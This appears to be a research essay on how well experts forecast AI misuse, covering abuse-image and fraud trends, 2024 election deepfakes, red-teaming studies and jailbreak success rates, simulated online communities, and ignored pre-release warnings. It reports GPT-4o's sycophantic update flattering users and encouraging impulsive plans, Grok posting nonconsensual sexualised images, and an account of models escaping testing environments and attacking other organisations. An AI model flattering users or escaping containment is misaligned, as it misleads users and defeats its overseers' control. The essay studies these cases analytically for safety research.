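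A smaller count, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), is better evidence of growth. The IWF is a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, and its analysts examine the pictures themselves. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be 2.8 times the 2025 total. The count depends on where the analysts search, but it isn't inflated by an ambiguous box on a form. The child-safety specialists were right that the number of images would grow, and probably right that it would grow fast.

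They also had the advantage of describing a problem that had already begun. One told Kelley and colleagues that the workload was sometimes growing by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed flat. Expecting that trend to continue was sensible, but it took less foresight than identifying the problem in 2019 would have.

Specialists in hate and harassment expected AI to widen the range of both attackers and targets. Someone who wanted to fake a humiliating picture no longer needed skill with image software, so the victims would include teachers and schoolchildren as well as celebrities. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported nude or sexual images of themselves have since said the images were faked or manipulated, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. Some may be mistaken about how the images were made. The 2019 ranking of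 crimes had left out the harm from faked sexual images, which users of Grok, the chatbot on X, later inflicted on strangers in public.

Scam specialists expected AI to lead to many more scammers and victims by making fraud cheaper and easier, but they thought defenders would improve too. The losses that victims reported to the FBI rose by a third, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, and then by about a quarter, to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Fraud is clearly growing, but these totals don't show how much of the growth is due to AI, and the growth rate did not rise as the models improved. The totals also measure money, whereas the specialists predicted numbers of people.

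Specialists in violent extremism described propaganda entertaining enough that people would share it without noticing its message, and chatbots that befriend and recruit people. They had already seen some of this. One participant also expected that within one or two years a model would make it easy to produce 3D-printed weapons, and called this inevitable. Scoring that prediction would require a definition of "easy." A better question would name a type of weapon and set a test, such as whether a novice can make a working one in a week with the model's help.

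### The 2024 elections

Some of the most prominent warnings about AI misuse concerned elections. Many experts feared that deepfakes would mislead voters in 2024, when countries with about half of the world's people held elections. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and armed conflict. The predicted type of misuse occurred the same month, when voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a faked voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary.

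The specialists were much less accurate about scale. After the American election, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that Wired magazine had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that many of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the British, French and European elections. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified around the year's major votes.

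Each count has gaps. Wired's collection depended on what people noticed, a private message can mislead without going viral, and Meta had an interest in a low figure. None measures how many votes a fake changed. But the counts come from different organisations using different methods, and all are far below what the warnings had led people to expect.

Precautions may partly explain why fewer election deepfakes appeared than predicted, as people who gave the warnings can argue. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. American regulators had also declared AI-generated voices in unsolicited calls illegal soon after the New Hampshire incident. But anyone could still download models without such restrictions, and a child-safety specialist told Kelley and colleagues that offenders had used them to make child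 abuse images. If demand for election deepfakes had been comparable, more of them should have appeared.

Another reply is that the harm was subtler than a fake that swings a vote. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI, an effect known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. One participant in the harassment workshop described the liar's dividend as already happening. It deserves credit as a separate prediction, but a few false denials don't make a forecast of a wave of deceptive videos right.

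The harm may also have been delayed, because models have improved a great deal since 2024. But this forecast can't be proved wrong if its deadline can always move to the next election. To make it testable, people who believe it should state now how many deceptive fakes would have to reach how many voters, and by which election.

The specialists in the election workshop thought AI might have only a modest effect, because the internet was already full of false claims about elections and platforms already handled them badly. They expected deepfakes and personalised messages to add to the problem, but worried more about older forms of propaganda and a poor supply of reliable information. This is probably the most impressive prediction that Kelley and colleagues collected, because it was more restrained than the public debate at the time.

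It also fits the argument that community veterans understand misuse through what people already do. However, all five workshops took place after Taiwan and Indonesia had voted, and the last took place after the American election, so the participants may have been describing some events that had already happened.

### A forecast from past counts

Specialists deserve credit only for what their forecasts add to a simple extension of the trend. A team at a forecasting hackathon extended the trend by fitting a statistical model to the AI Incident Database. The model projects 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030, or growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years. It projects the fastest growth in malicious use, misinformation and failures of system safety.

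The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for modeling counts of events. It assumes that incidents occur independently and that the expected number is multiplied by the same factor each year, though the team allowed the factor to change around 2021, when counts began to climb. Counts in a Poisson model typically deviate from the expected number by about its square root, so a year with 400 expected incidents would usually land within about 20 of 400. Real counts vary much more, partly because one popular app or one scandal can produce many incidents. To get wider, more realistic ranges, the team ran many simulations with varied assumptions and adjusted them based on the model's past errors. A separate model estimated how the total would divide among types of harm.

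They also tested the method on the years 2022 to 2024, using only earlier data. It did not always beat a simple rule that carried the recent average forward, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. Three years are too few to show that it will work until 2030. The projection also assumes that growth won't level off, and it ignores new laws. Since it forecasts recorded incidents, more thorough reporting could make it come true even if harm doesn't increase.

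Even so, the model is a useful standard for judging the specialists. Most of their predictions were for more of something, such as propaganda, scammers or abuse images. As long as AI use is growing quickly, a curve fitted to past counts will predict those increases too. The specialists did better than the curve when they said who the new victims would be, explained why a hotline's figures would be misleading, or expected AI to matter less than people feared.

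| Prediction | Source | What came true | What did not, or remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked audio and video will be the most worrying AI crime | London crime workshop, 2019 | Large frauds using deepfakes | No incident count can test the order of the ranking |
| Terrorists will use driverless vehicles as weapons | London crime workshop, 2019 | Nothing known so far | The forecast runs until 2034 |
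| AI-assisted abuse of individuals is a minor threat | London crime workshop, 2019 | Little | Faked sexual images spread widely, and the list had no category for them |
| Language models will help propagandists | Goldstein and colleagues | States and commercial firms used them | Little sign of larger audiences; undetected campaigns are unknown |
| AI trolling will be manageable on r/changemyview | *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* | Members cared most about human connection, as the moderators thought | Moderators learned of covert AI accounts only when the researchers told them |
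| AI will overwhelm the child-safety system | Kelley and colleagues | Confirmed AI images rose quickly | Total hotline reports barely rose, and Amazon's reports distorted the AI figures |
| Ordinary people will become targets | Kelley and colleagues | Hundreds of British under-18s reported faked or manipulated images | No earlier count to compare with |
| There will be many more scammers and victims | Kelley and colleagues | Reported losses kept rising | AI's share is unknown, and growth did not speed up |
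| AI will have a modest effect on elections | Kelley and colleagues | Counts for 2024 found few influential deepfakes | Some or all of the voting was over when the specialists met |
| Deepfakes will seriously disrupt the 2024 elections | Widespread expert warnings | Isolated cases, such as the New Hampshire calls | The expected scale |
| Recorded incidents will rise 6 to 11 times by 2030 | Hackathon model | Not yet due | Growth in reporting could produce the same result |

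## Who finds failures in testing before release

The specialists who predicted deepfakes, scams and propaganda answered different questions in different years, and nobody asked developers the same questions. Red teaming allows a fairer comparison because testers from different backgrounds can attack the same system under the same rules.

### What counts as a finding

The usual score in red teaming is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce an answer the product's rules forbid. Some teams use finer scales. According to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, the safety firm ActiveFence has used five grades, partly to separate models that refuse a dangerous request from models that fail to understand it. The distinction matters because a model that is safe only because it fails to understand such requests may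 become unsafe when its developer improves it.

Raters often disagree about whether a model has failed. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind and its January 2024 trial, in which 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, and a third gave an opinion if their ratings were at least two points apart. The raters' agreement was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed, for example, about whether a short story containing a stereotype promoted it.

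A team may also report more failures simply because it tested more thoroughly. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from the industry group Technology Coalition, points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 tests than in 10 million.

Even a carefully measured success rate covers only part of what a forecast needs. Suppose that *U* people can use the image bot, a share *t* of them try to make it produce a degrading picture, and each of these makes *k* attempts that work with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, the expected number of people who succeed is

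*U* × *t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

A red team estimates *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* is 2% and people give up after ten attempts, about 18% of those who try will succeed. With a million users, about two people will succeed if one user in 100,000 tries, and about 1,800 if one in 100 tries. The red team's result is the same in both cases. A moderator's experience is relevant to how many people will try and how soon they will give up, which the test doesn't measure. She would also know that the attempts are not independent, because the first person to succeed will tell the others how.

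Weidinger and colleagues provide some evidence on whether testers look in the right places. They sorted conversations from three red-teaming exercises into 20 themes, along with conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. The other two exercises involved crowdworkers hired by Anthropic and volunteers at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in 2023. These were the shares for five of the themes:

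| Theme | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON volunteers | STAR testers | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Bias about gender and race | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

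The testers almost entirely missed the subjects that real users complained about most. The STAR testers wrote so much about gender and race because their instructions told them to. Users who get a chatbot to help them harm somebody have no reason to flag the conversation, so the 0.4% doesn't show how common misuse is. The exercises also used different models. The table is better evidence that a team looking for malicious use will overlook ordinary failures than that it looks for the wrong kinds of malicious use.

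### Where trust and safety staff already test

Social media companies first relied on their own engineers and other employees to decide what was harmful, and these employees often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) worry in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that AI companies will repeat the mistake. Employees know how the models work, but they may have little training in other subjects relevant to harm.

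Some companies have used outside testers. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test the model, most of them from trust and safety or cybersecurity. Community veterans have therefore played a large part in at least one important pre-release test. There seems to be no public comparison of their findings with those of the security specialists.

OpenAI's experts and Anthropic's crowdworkers are hard to compare because they tested different models and had different tasks. Ofcom reports that OpenAI's experts each spent 10 to 40 hours and apparently earned about $100 an hour. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour, and they produced nearly 40,000 prompts in eight months. To find out whether specialists are worth roughly five times the pay, a company would have to give both groups the same model and the same budget, then count the distinct failures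 each found. No published trial appears to have done this.

Ofcom reports that OpenAI found its software labelled content about as well as moderators with minimal training, but that experienced and extensively trained moderators did better than both. The result dates from 2024 or earlier, so software may have caught up. It also covers only recognising a bad answer, and a tester has to provoke one as well.

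Official and industry guidance favours including trust and safety professionals in testing. Ofcom suggests that a red team combine generalists, such as software testers and hackers, with technical specialists and "domain specialists", including trust and safety professionals. The Technology Coalition wants testing to be "expert-informed" and also names trust and safety practitioners. One of its reasons is that testers generally can't try to generate child abuse images without breaking the law, so someone who knows how offenders behave has to choose lawful tests that still reveal the weakness.

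Neither document measures whether specialists find more failures, but Ofcom's worked example shows where it expects them to be useful. In the example, an imaginary social media service tests a new chatbot for content that encourages eating disorders, which takes 143 working days in total. A specialist in the harm spends 33 days planning, analysing and reporting, but takes no part in the 55 days of running the tests.

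### How much background a tester needs

Many people can make a chatbot fail without knowing much about AI or abuse. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, offered rewards to outside hackers who could get its AI features to produce any of about 100 kinds of forbidden image. Ofcom reports that a member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the hackers "did not know much about AI" but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) summarises a study in which Yu and colleagues watched 92 people of varied backgrounds try to get around chatbots' safeguards. People with no computing training often succeeded, though those who rated their own knowledge of the subject higher tended to do better.

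Tests of released products suggest the same. Covert testers from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. In late 2025, other testers posed as users planning violence, and chatbots gave them usable help in about 75% of responses, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The results varied greatly by product. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, compared with an average of 12% across all the chatbots. Who does the testing may therefore matter less than which chatbot is tested.

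These results weaken the case for hiring veterans to find obvious failures, but they are weaker evidence about subtle ones. A specialist may recognise a local insult, a coded phrase or an apparently friendly remark that members of a group would find demeaning. ActiveFence had experts in child safety, suicide, hate speech and misinformation write more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, with native speakers who knew the local politics. The Bengali prompts used the vocabulary of a particular nationalist movement, which an outsider probably wouldn't have known. But ActiveFence didn't have outsiders attempt the same task, so the exercise can't show how much the experts added.

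Weidinger and colleagues asked testers to get a chatbot to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the group, who might know from experience what people say about them, made about half of the attacks, and outsiders made the rest. The researchers compared members and outsiders both as attackers and as raters of the resulting conversations.

| Result | Members of the group | Outsiders | *p*-value |
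|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Hate speech conversations that raters marked as breaking the rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations that raters marked as breaking the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if membership made no difference. Members were no better than outsiders at breaking the assigned rule, and their lead on breaking any rule could easily be due to chance. But as raters, they marked more of the hate speech conversations as failures. They objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark.

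First-hand knowledge seems to have helped people notice failures more than it helped them cause any. But there was no answer key to check their ratings against, and group members may have had a lower threshold for calling something hateful. They may also have had no advantage as attackers because the instructions specified the rule, the target group and how aggressive to be. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it harder to use their expertise under such constraints. Belonging to a group is also different experience from moderating one. The trial used fact-checkers and medical professionals as raters for some rules, but had no separate group of moderators.

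Public competitions could in principle fill that gap, because they admit almost anyone. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one run in autumn 2024 with the American standards agency NIST and open to every adult resident of the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to make mistakes, and a film guide to reveal endings. Knowing how trolls behave would have been little help with the last of these tasks. The 30 highest scorers then tested office software at a security conference. The organisers had invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers, policymakers and others, but they did not list moderators, and they report no scores by background.

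Other competitions are aimed at a narrower public. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with cash prizes on Gray Swan Arena, a website for security researchers. A moderator could have entered, but the tasks were close to the work security researchers already do. To compare the two groups more fairly, organisers would need to record each contestant's background, include tasks such as humiliating a stranger in front of an audience, and have judges score the answers without knowing who produced them.

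### Hobbyists and the missing trolls

People began trying to make ChatGPT misbehave within hours of its release, mostly without pay. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of the most active people in December 2022 and January 2023. They included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because the researchers approached twelve people who were not men and only four agreed to take part.

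Most of them did it out of curiosity or for fun. Some worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses, and others wanted a job or liked the attention. One, who had performed improvised comedy, enjoyed publishing the results and replying to people who responded. They learned from one another on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and were careful to give credit. They are a good source of failures, but most kept no organised record of what they had tried, so they can't reliably estimate how often their attempts succeeded.

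Inie and colleagues did not recruit former trolls as a group, and the people they interviewed described their own intentions as harmless. Their motives still overlap with those of trolls. Quinn, the game developer, had insulted people to bond with friends, and some of the hobbyists also liked an audience. Unlike trolls, though, hobbyists want a reaction from a machine rather than a person. Somebody who has spent years provoking people might be no better than a hobbyist at getting past the image bot's filter but much better at guessing whose photograph users will choose, though nobody seems to have tested this.

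The hobbyists also disagreed about which failures matter. One said that people are either racist or not, so it made no difference whether an AI said racist things. Another thought that a rude answer in a private chat was harmless, but that a bot on social media was dangerous because users could trick it into abusing somebody else. A moderator would probably make the same distinction, and it fits the image bot well. But the second hobbyist was thinking of bots that people had already abused, so he was drawing on past failures more than predicting new ones.

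### People against programs

Companies increasingly use software to write the attacks, judge the answers, or both. The largest comparison of software with human testers comes from Dreadnode, a company that runs a website of AI security puzzles. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. In most puzzles the user had to get a language model to reveal protected information or do something its instructions forbade.

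Users solved 49% of the puzzles they tried, though only about 2% of their attempts worked. They solved 69.5% when they used automation and 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. Those who relied on automation alone did best, at 76.9%. Users who worked by hand were sometimes faster on puzzles that needed a creative idea.

The users chose their own methods, so this was not an experiment. Someone who can write a program to attack a model probably knows more about security and is more determined than someone who types a few prompts and leaves. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer. Some of the 22-point gap must come from these differences between users. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who was using automation from the speed, number and content of the requests. They counted anyone who mixed the two methods as automated. On the other hand, AI systems have improved a great deal since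 March 2025, so today's automated attackers are probably stronger than those in the study.

The puzzles suited automation because a program could check immediately whether an attempt had worked. It is much harder to write a program that can determine whether an altered photograph would humiliate the woman in it. The Technology Coalition similarly expects automated testing to give broader coverage and human experts to find new kinds of attack and subtler failures. That seems reasonable, but the Dreadnode data can't confirm it because none of the puzzles involved abuse within a community.

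Automation may also affect how people learn to find failures. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push for automated red teaming with the earlier automation of content moderation and argues that software should support testers and help them develop expertise.

### Simulated communities

In ordinary red teaming, one or a few people talk to a model, so it can't show what happens when thousands of users watch and copy one another. Some researchers try to study this with simulated communities, in which language models play the users. In *Social Simulacra* (2022), Park, Popowski and colleagues built an early simulation for people who want to start a forum on Reddit.

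The designer writes down the forum's purpose and rules and describes about ten typical members. A language model expands these into 1,000 invented people, some of whom may be trolls. The program then picks a member, has the model write a post in that person's voice, and adds replies from others. The designer can insert a troll into any conversation, test a moderator's response, or run the same scene several times to see how else it might go. After reading the results, the designer can change the rules and start again.

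Park and colleagues first tested whether the conversations looked real. They used GPT-3 to recreate 50 forums that had opened after the model's release, so that it could not repeat text from its training data. People saw one real and one generated conversation from each forum and had to pick the real one. They were wrong 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When paid workers had written the fake conversations, people were wrong only 32% of the time.

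The researchers then gave the tool to 16 people who had all designed or moderated an online space. Thirteen found it daunting to imagine how a new community might succeed or fail. One had written no rules, explaining, "I can't really think of many adversarial situations." Yet 15 were not surprised when the tool showed them how a troll might respond to a post they had written. After reading the first set of simulated conversations, 15 revised their designs, mostly to prevent abuse they had not planned for.

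People with relevant experience struggled to name failures unaided, which is some evidence against the idea that veterans see misuse first. However, few of them may count as veterans, since most were young and some had run only a mailing list or a workplace chat. They did recognise plausible problems when shown examples, and Park and colleagues think the examples reminded them of things they had seen before. The matched raters in the STAR trial were also better at recognising failures than at producing them. If moderators' knowledge is partly tacit, a company may learn more by showing them twenty simulated threads about the image bot than by asking for a list of dangers.

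Park and colleagues are clear, however, that the simulated threads are not meant to predict what will happen. The tool can also miss a danger, and a designer who has read hundreds of simulated posts may then feel safer than she should.

Later researchers have focused on whether simulated users behave like real ones. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that language models can produce realistic group discussions, but calls for better ways to check whether the simulated users react as people would. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", because many studies only ask people whether the output seems plausible. Two other papers state their objections in their titles: *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*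 (2026).

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more careful checks in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They simulated the technology forum of Voat, a former Reddit rival with a largely right-wing membership. They ran the 30-day simulation 30 times and compared the results with 30 real periods of the same length. They used a model without the usual safety training because ordinary models are too polite to argue like Voat's members.

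The simulation had about the right number of users and original posts. This match is less impressive because the researchers had set the size and activity of the population from other periods of the same forum. Nobody would have such figures for a product that has not launched. The simulated users wrote too many comments, and the same pairs of users met again less often than on the real forum. Each simulated user started every exchange without any memory of its own, so the simulation couldn't reproduce grudges between users, and knowing about those grudges is much of a volunteer moderator's advantage.

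The simulation's original posts were also much more toxic than the real ones, while its comments were milder. This mistake would matter a great deal for the image bot, because the abuse happens in the replies. A company that trusted such a simulation might check the photographs people post but not the replies.

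## Whether warnings change release decisions

A tester who finds a failure may have no influence on the release. Some people think the main problem is that companies already get the warnings they need from staff, advisers and outsiders, and release the product anyway. If so, a company would gain little from better forecasters until it started acting on those warnings.

A case supports this view only if someone warned of a failure before the release, the warning reached a person who could act on it, and that kind of failure then happened. Tay doesn't qualify, because there is no known warning from before its launch. Several later cases come closer to meeting these conditions.

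### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and other qualities. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers also spent a long time talking to each new version, which the company called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions.

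The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but none of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these impressions and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It described the launch as "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

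The A/B test was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had begun using the same kind of rating as one of the signals for training the model, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test based on their ratings then scores it well. The designers' doubts were valuable because they didn't depend on what users liked.

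It is less clear that the designers foresaw the failure. According to OpenAI, no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers worried more about changes in tone and style. The testers' description, "slightly off", doesn't identify a specific failure or what an engineer should fix, and almost any later complaint would have seemed to confirm it. People who trust experienced judgment can reply that the testers sensed a problem the measurements missed, as one would expect if some of their knowledge was tacit.

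*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a different account, based on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the update had seemed off, too eager to keep conversations going and extravagant in its praise of users. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the channel existed before the launch, as the article implies, the testers had identified the fault. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, OpenAI had the right diagnosis but no procedure that required anyone to weigh it.

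Even if a clear objection had stopped the April update, users would have been left with a milder form of the same sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March one.

The episode is also indirect evidence about community veterans. The testers were model designers, and the failure was the product's own behaviour rather than misuse. OpenAI had investigators whose work resembled trust and safety, but they were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations. People who had spent years on misuse might well have looked for the same problems.

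### What OpenAI's staff had already said

OpenAI had heard of sycophancy long before April 2025. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for the problem in 2022. OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy among the behaviours that ChatGPT should avoid, but had not yet added a test for it to its launch process.

An older warning concerned people's attachment to chatbots. In 2020, an app called Replika used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees then argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika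 use the technology. Krueger thought it was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked.

Krueger has since said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Employees were indeed arguing about the risk years before ChatGPT's users came to harm. Those who were worried also seem to have got much of what they wanted, at least for a few years. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

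*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Straits Times, describes a more recent warning that failed completely. Two employees e-mailed top executives about weak security in the testing of new models. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, models escaped from their testing environments and attacked other organisations. This case meets the standard better than the GPT-4o case because both the warning and the failure concerned security. However, the warning came from people who understood OpenAI's systems, so it supports the view that companies ignore warnings but not the view that moderators give the best ones.

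### Grok's pictures and ChatGPT's adult mode

The imaginary image bot closely resembles Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. Around the end of 2025, users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted many of the altered pictures publicly. Fortune (2026) reports that European regulators opened investigations into the sexualised material, including deepfake nudes.

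Reuters reported in January 2026 that campaigners, including an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, had warned in a letter the previous year that xAI was close to unleashing "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". The Midas Project dated its warning to August, about four months before the wave of pictures. The campaigners gave no probability or deadline, but they correctly identified the company, the kind of failure and roughly its scale. This shows that people outside a company can foresee misuse, but since the signatories were campaigners, it doesn't show that moderators do it best.

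The evidence of warnings inside xAI is weaker. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) repeats a February 2026 report in which former employees said that Musk was working to make Grok "more unhinged" and that staff had become disillusioned by the company's disregard for safety. These former employees spoke after the scandal, and they criticized the company's attitude rather than making a prediction about its image tool. There is not yet good evidence that xAI's own staff objected beforehand.

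OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode", which would let users have pornographic conversations with ChatGPT, is a rare case in which advisers objected and the release did not go ahead. A member of the company's eight-person wellbeing advisory council told reporters in February 2026 that the council had explicitly opposed the feature, and a second source confirmed this. OpenAI at first decided to go ahead anyway, but in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

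The council deserves little of the credit for the delay. Employees had argued that pornography contradicted the company's mission, and investors feared trouble with business customers and regulators. OpenAI was also cutting back its consumer projects as it prepared to go public. It said that it had delayed the feature to focus on higher priorities and still believed in treating adults like adults. Pulitzer Center concludes that the council's objection was apparently not enough on its own. Because the feature was never released, no one can check whether the objection was right.

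The council also seems to have talked mainly to people who already agreed with it. The member said that the employees it dealt with recognised these problems, but that the council had no idea where the rest of the company stood. Its members also didn't know how OpenAI had estimated the number of users showing signs of psychosis or mania. Advisers who can't see the data will find it hard to estimate the probability of the failures they warn about.

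### Why warnings get lost

One reason warnings fail to change release decisions is that they come too late. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Companies often brought in red teams just before releasing a finished product, when changing the basic design would have been expensive. By the time a moderator on such a team objects that an image bot posts its pictures in public, the developers have probably built everything else around that choice.

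Some teams also had little room to raise anything unexpected. At a large social media platform, a four-person team checked AI-generated comments against a fixed list of keywords and discussed only what was on it. An outsourced tester said he made up stories about weather disasters, which the bosses found entertaining enough to consider using as advertising. Later the bosses became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. He said they want the defenders, called the "blue team", to win.

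One company recruited particularly aggressive users, whom it called "high-quality users", and placed them among its professional testers to cause disruption, which is close to hiring former trolls. Ren and colleagues don't report whether these users found anything the professionals missed. More than half of the 17 people interviewed had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and several were university researchers, so the interviews show how warnings can get lost but not how often they do.

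The conflict may come from business incentives as well as procedure. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 moderation professionals from the technology industry and civil society, ranging from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. They agreed that good moderation is proactive, but Blackwell found that business incentives conflict with user safety and lead companies to underinvest in it. She quotes a description of trust and safety teams as "most often born in a crisis". A young AI company may therefore have nobody doing this work when it makes its first important release decisions.

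The workshops are good evidence of how these professionals see their employers, but weaker evidence that executives reject sound advice, because the executives may see their own reasons differently. Confidentiality agreements also keep many employees from talking about their work, so outsiders hear about few of the warnings that companies ignored, and probably even fewer of those that companies quietly acted on.

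Staff who see how people use a product may be too busy to warn anyone. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that combs through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. These employees may know more than anyone else about what can go wrong in private conversations, where forum moderators have little experience. But they read about harm after it has begun, and what they learn can affect the next release only if they have time to tell the people planning it.

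### Most alarms are false

Executives can reply that warnings are easy to raise and that most of them don't come true. If someone always has slight doubts, a company that waits for everyone to be satisfied will never release anything. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble.

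Hindsight can make an alarm look better than it was, as in one case that did not involve a product release. In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police about a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT. Management decided against it, and months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The shooting makes the employees' concern look obviously right, but they may have been just as alarmed by many users who never hurt anyone.

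OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Its criteria are flexible enough to cover a user who never mentions a target, a method or a time. This flexibility should help the company identify more dangerous people, but it will probably also lead the company to report more harmless users, such as people writing thrillers.

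Raising an alarm is riskier for some people than for others, though. A commentator who predicts disaster before every launch loses little when nothing happens, but an employee who objects may annoy the people who decide on promotions. Earlier research that Ren and colleagues summarise found that raising ethical concerns can become a personal liability. An employee who objects anyway has probably thought harder about the objection, so it deserves more weight. The same research suggests that companies will hear too few objections from the staff with the most to lose.

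### When a warning justifies a delay

A warning can be worth heeding even if it is probably wrong. Suppose that *p* is the chance of the failure given the warning, *H* is the harm it would do, *a* is the share of that harm that a delay would avert, and *C* is the cost of the delay. The company should delay if

*p* × *H* × *a* > *C*

or, in terms of the probability, if

*p* > *C* / (*H* × *a*)

If the harm is $40 million, and a delay would avert half of it and cost $2 million, the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. Any unit works if harm and cost are both measured in it.

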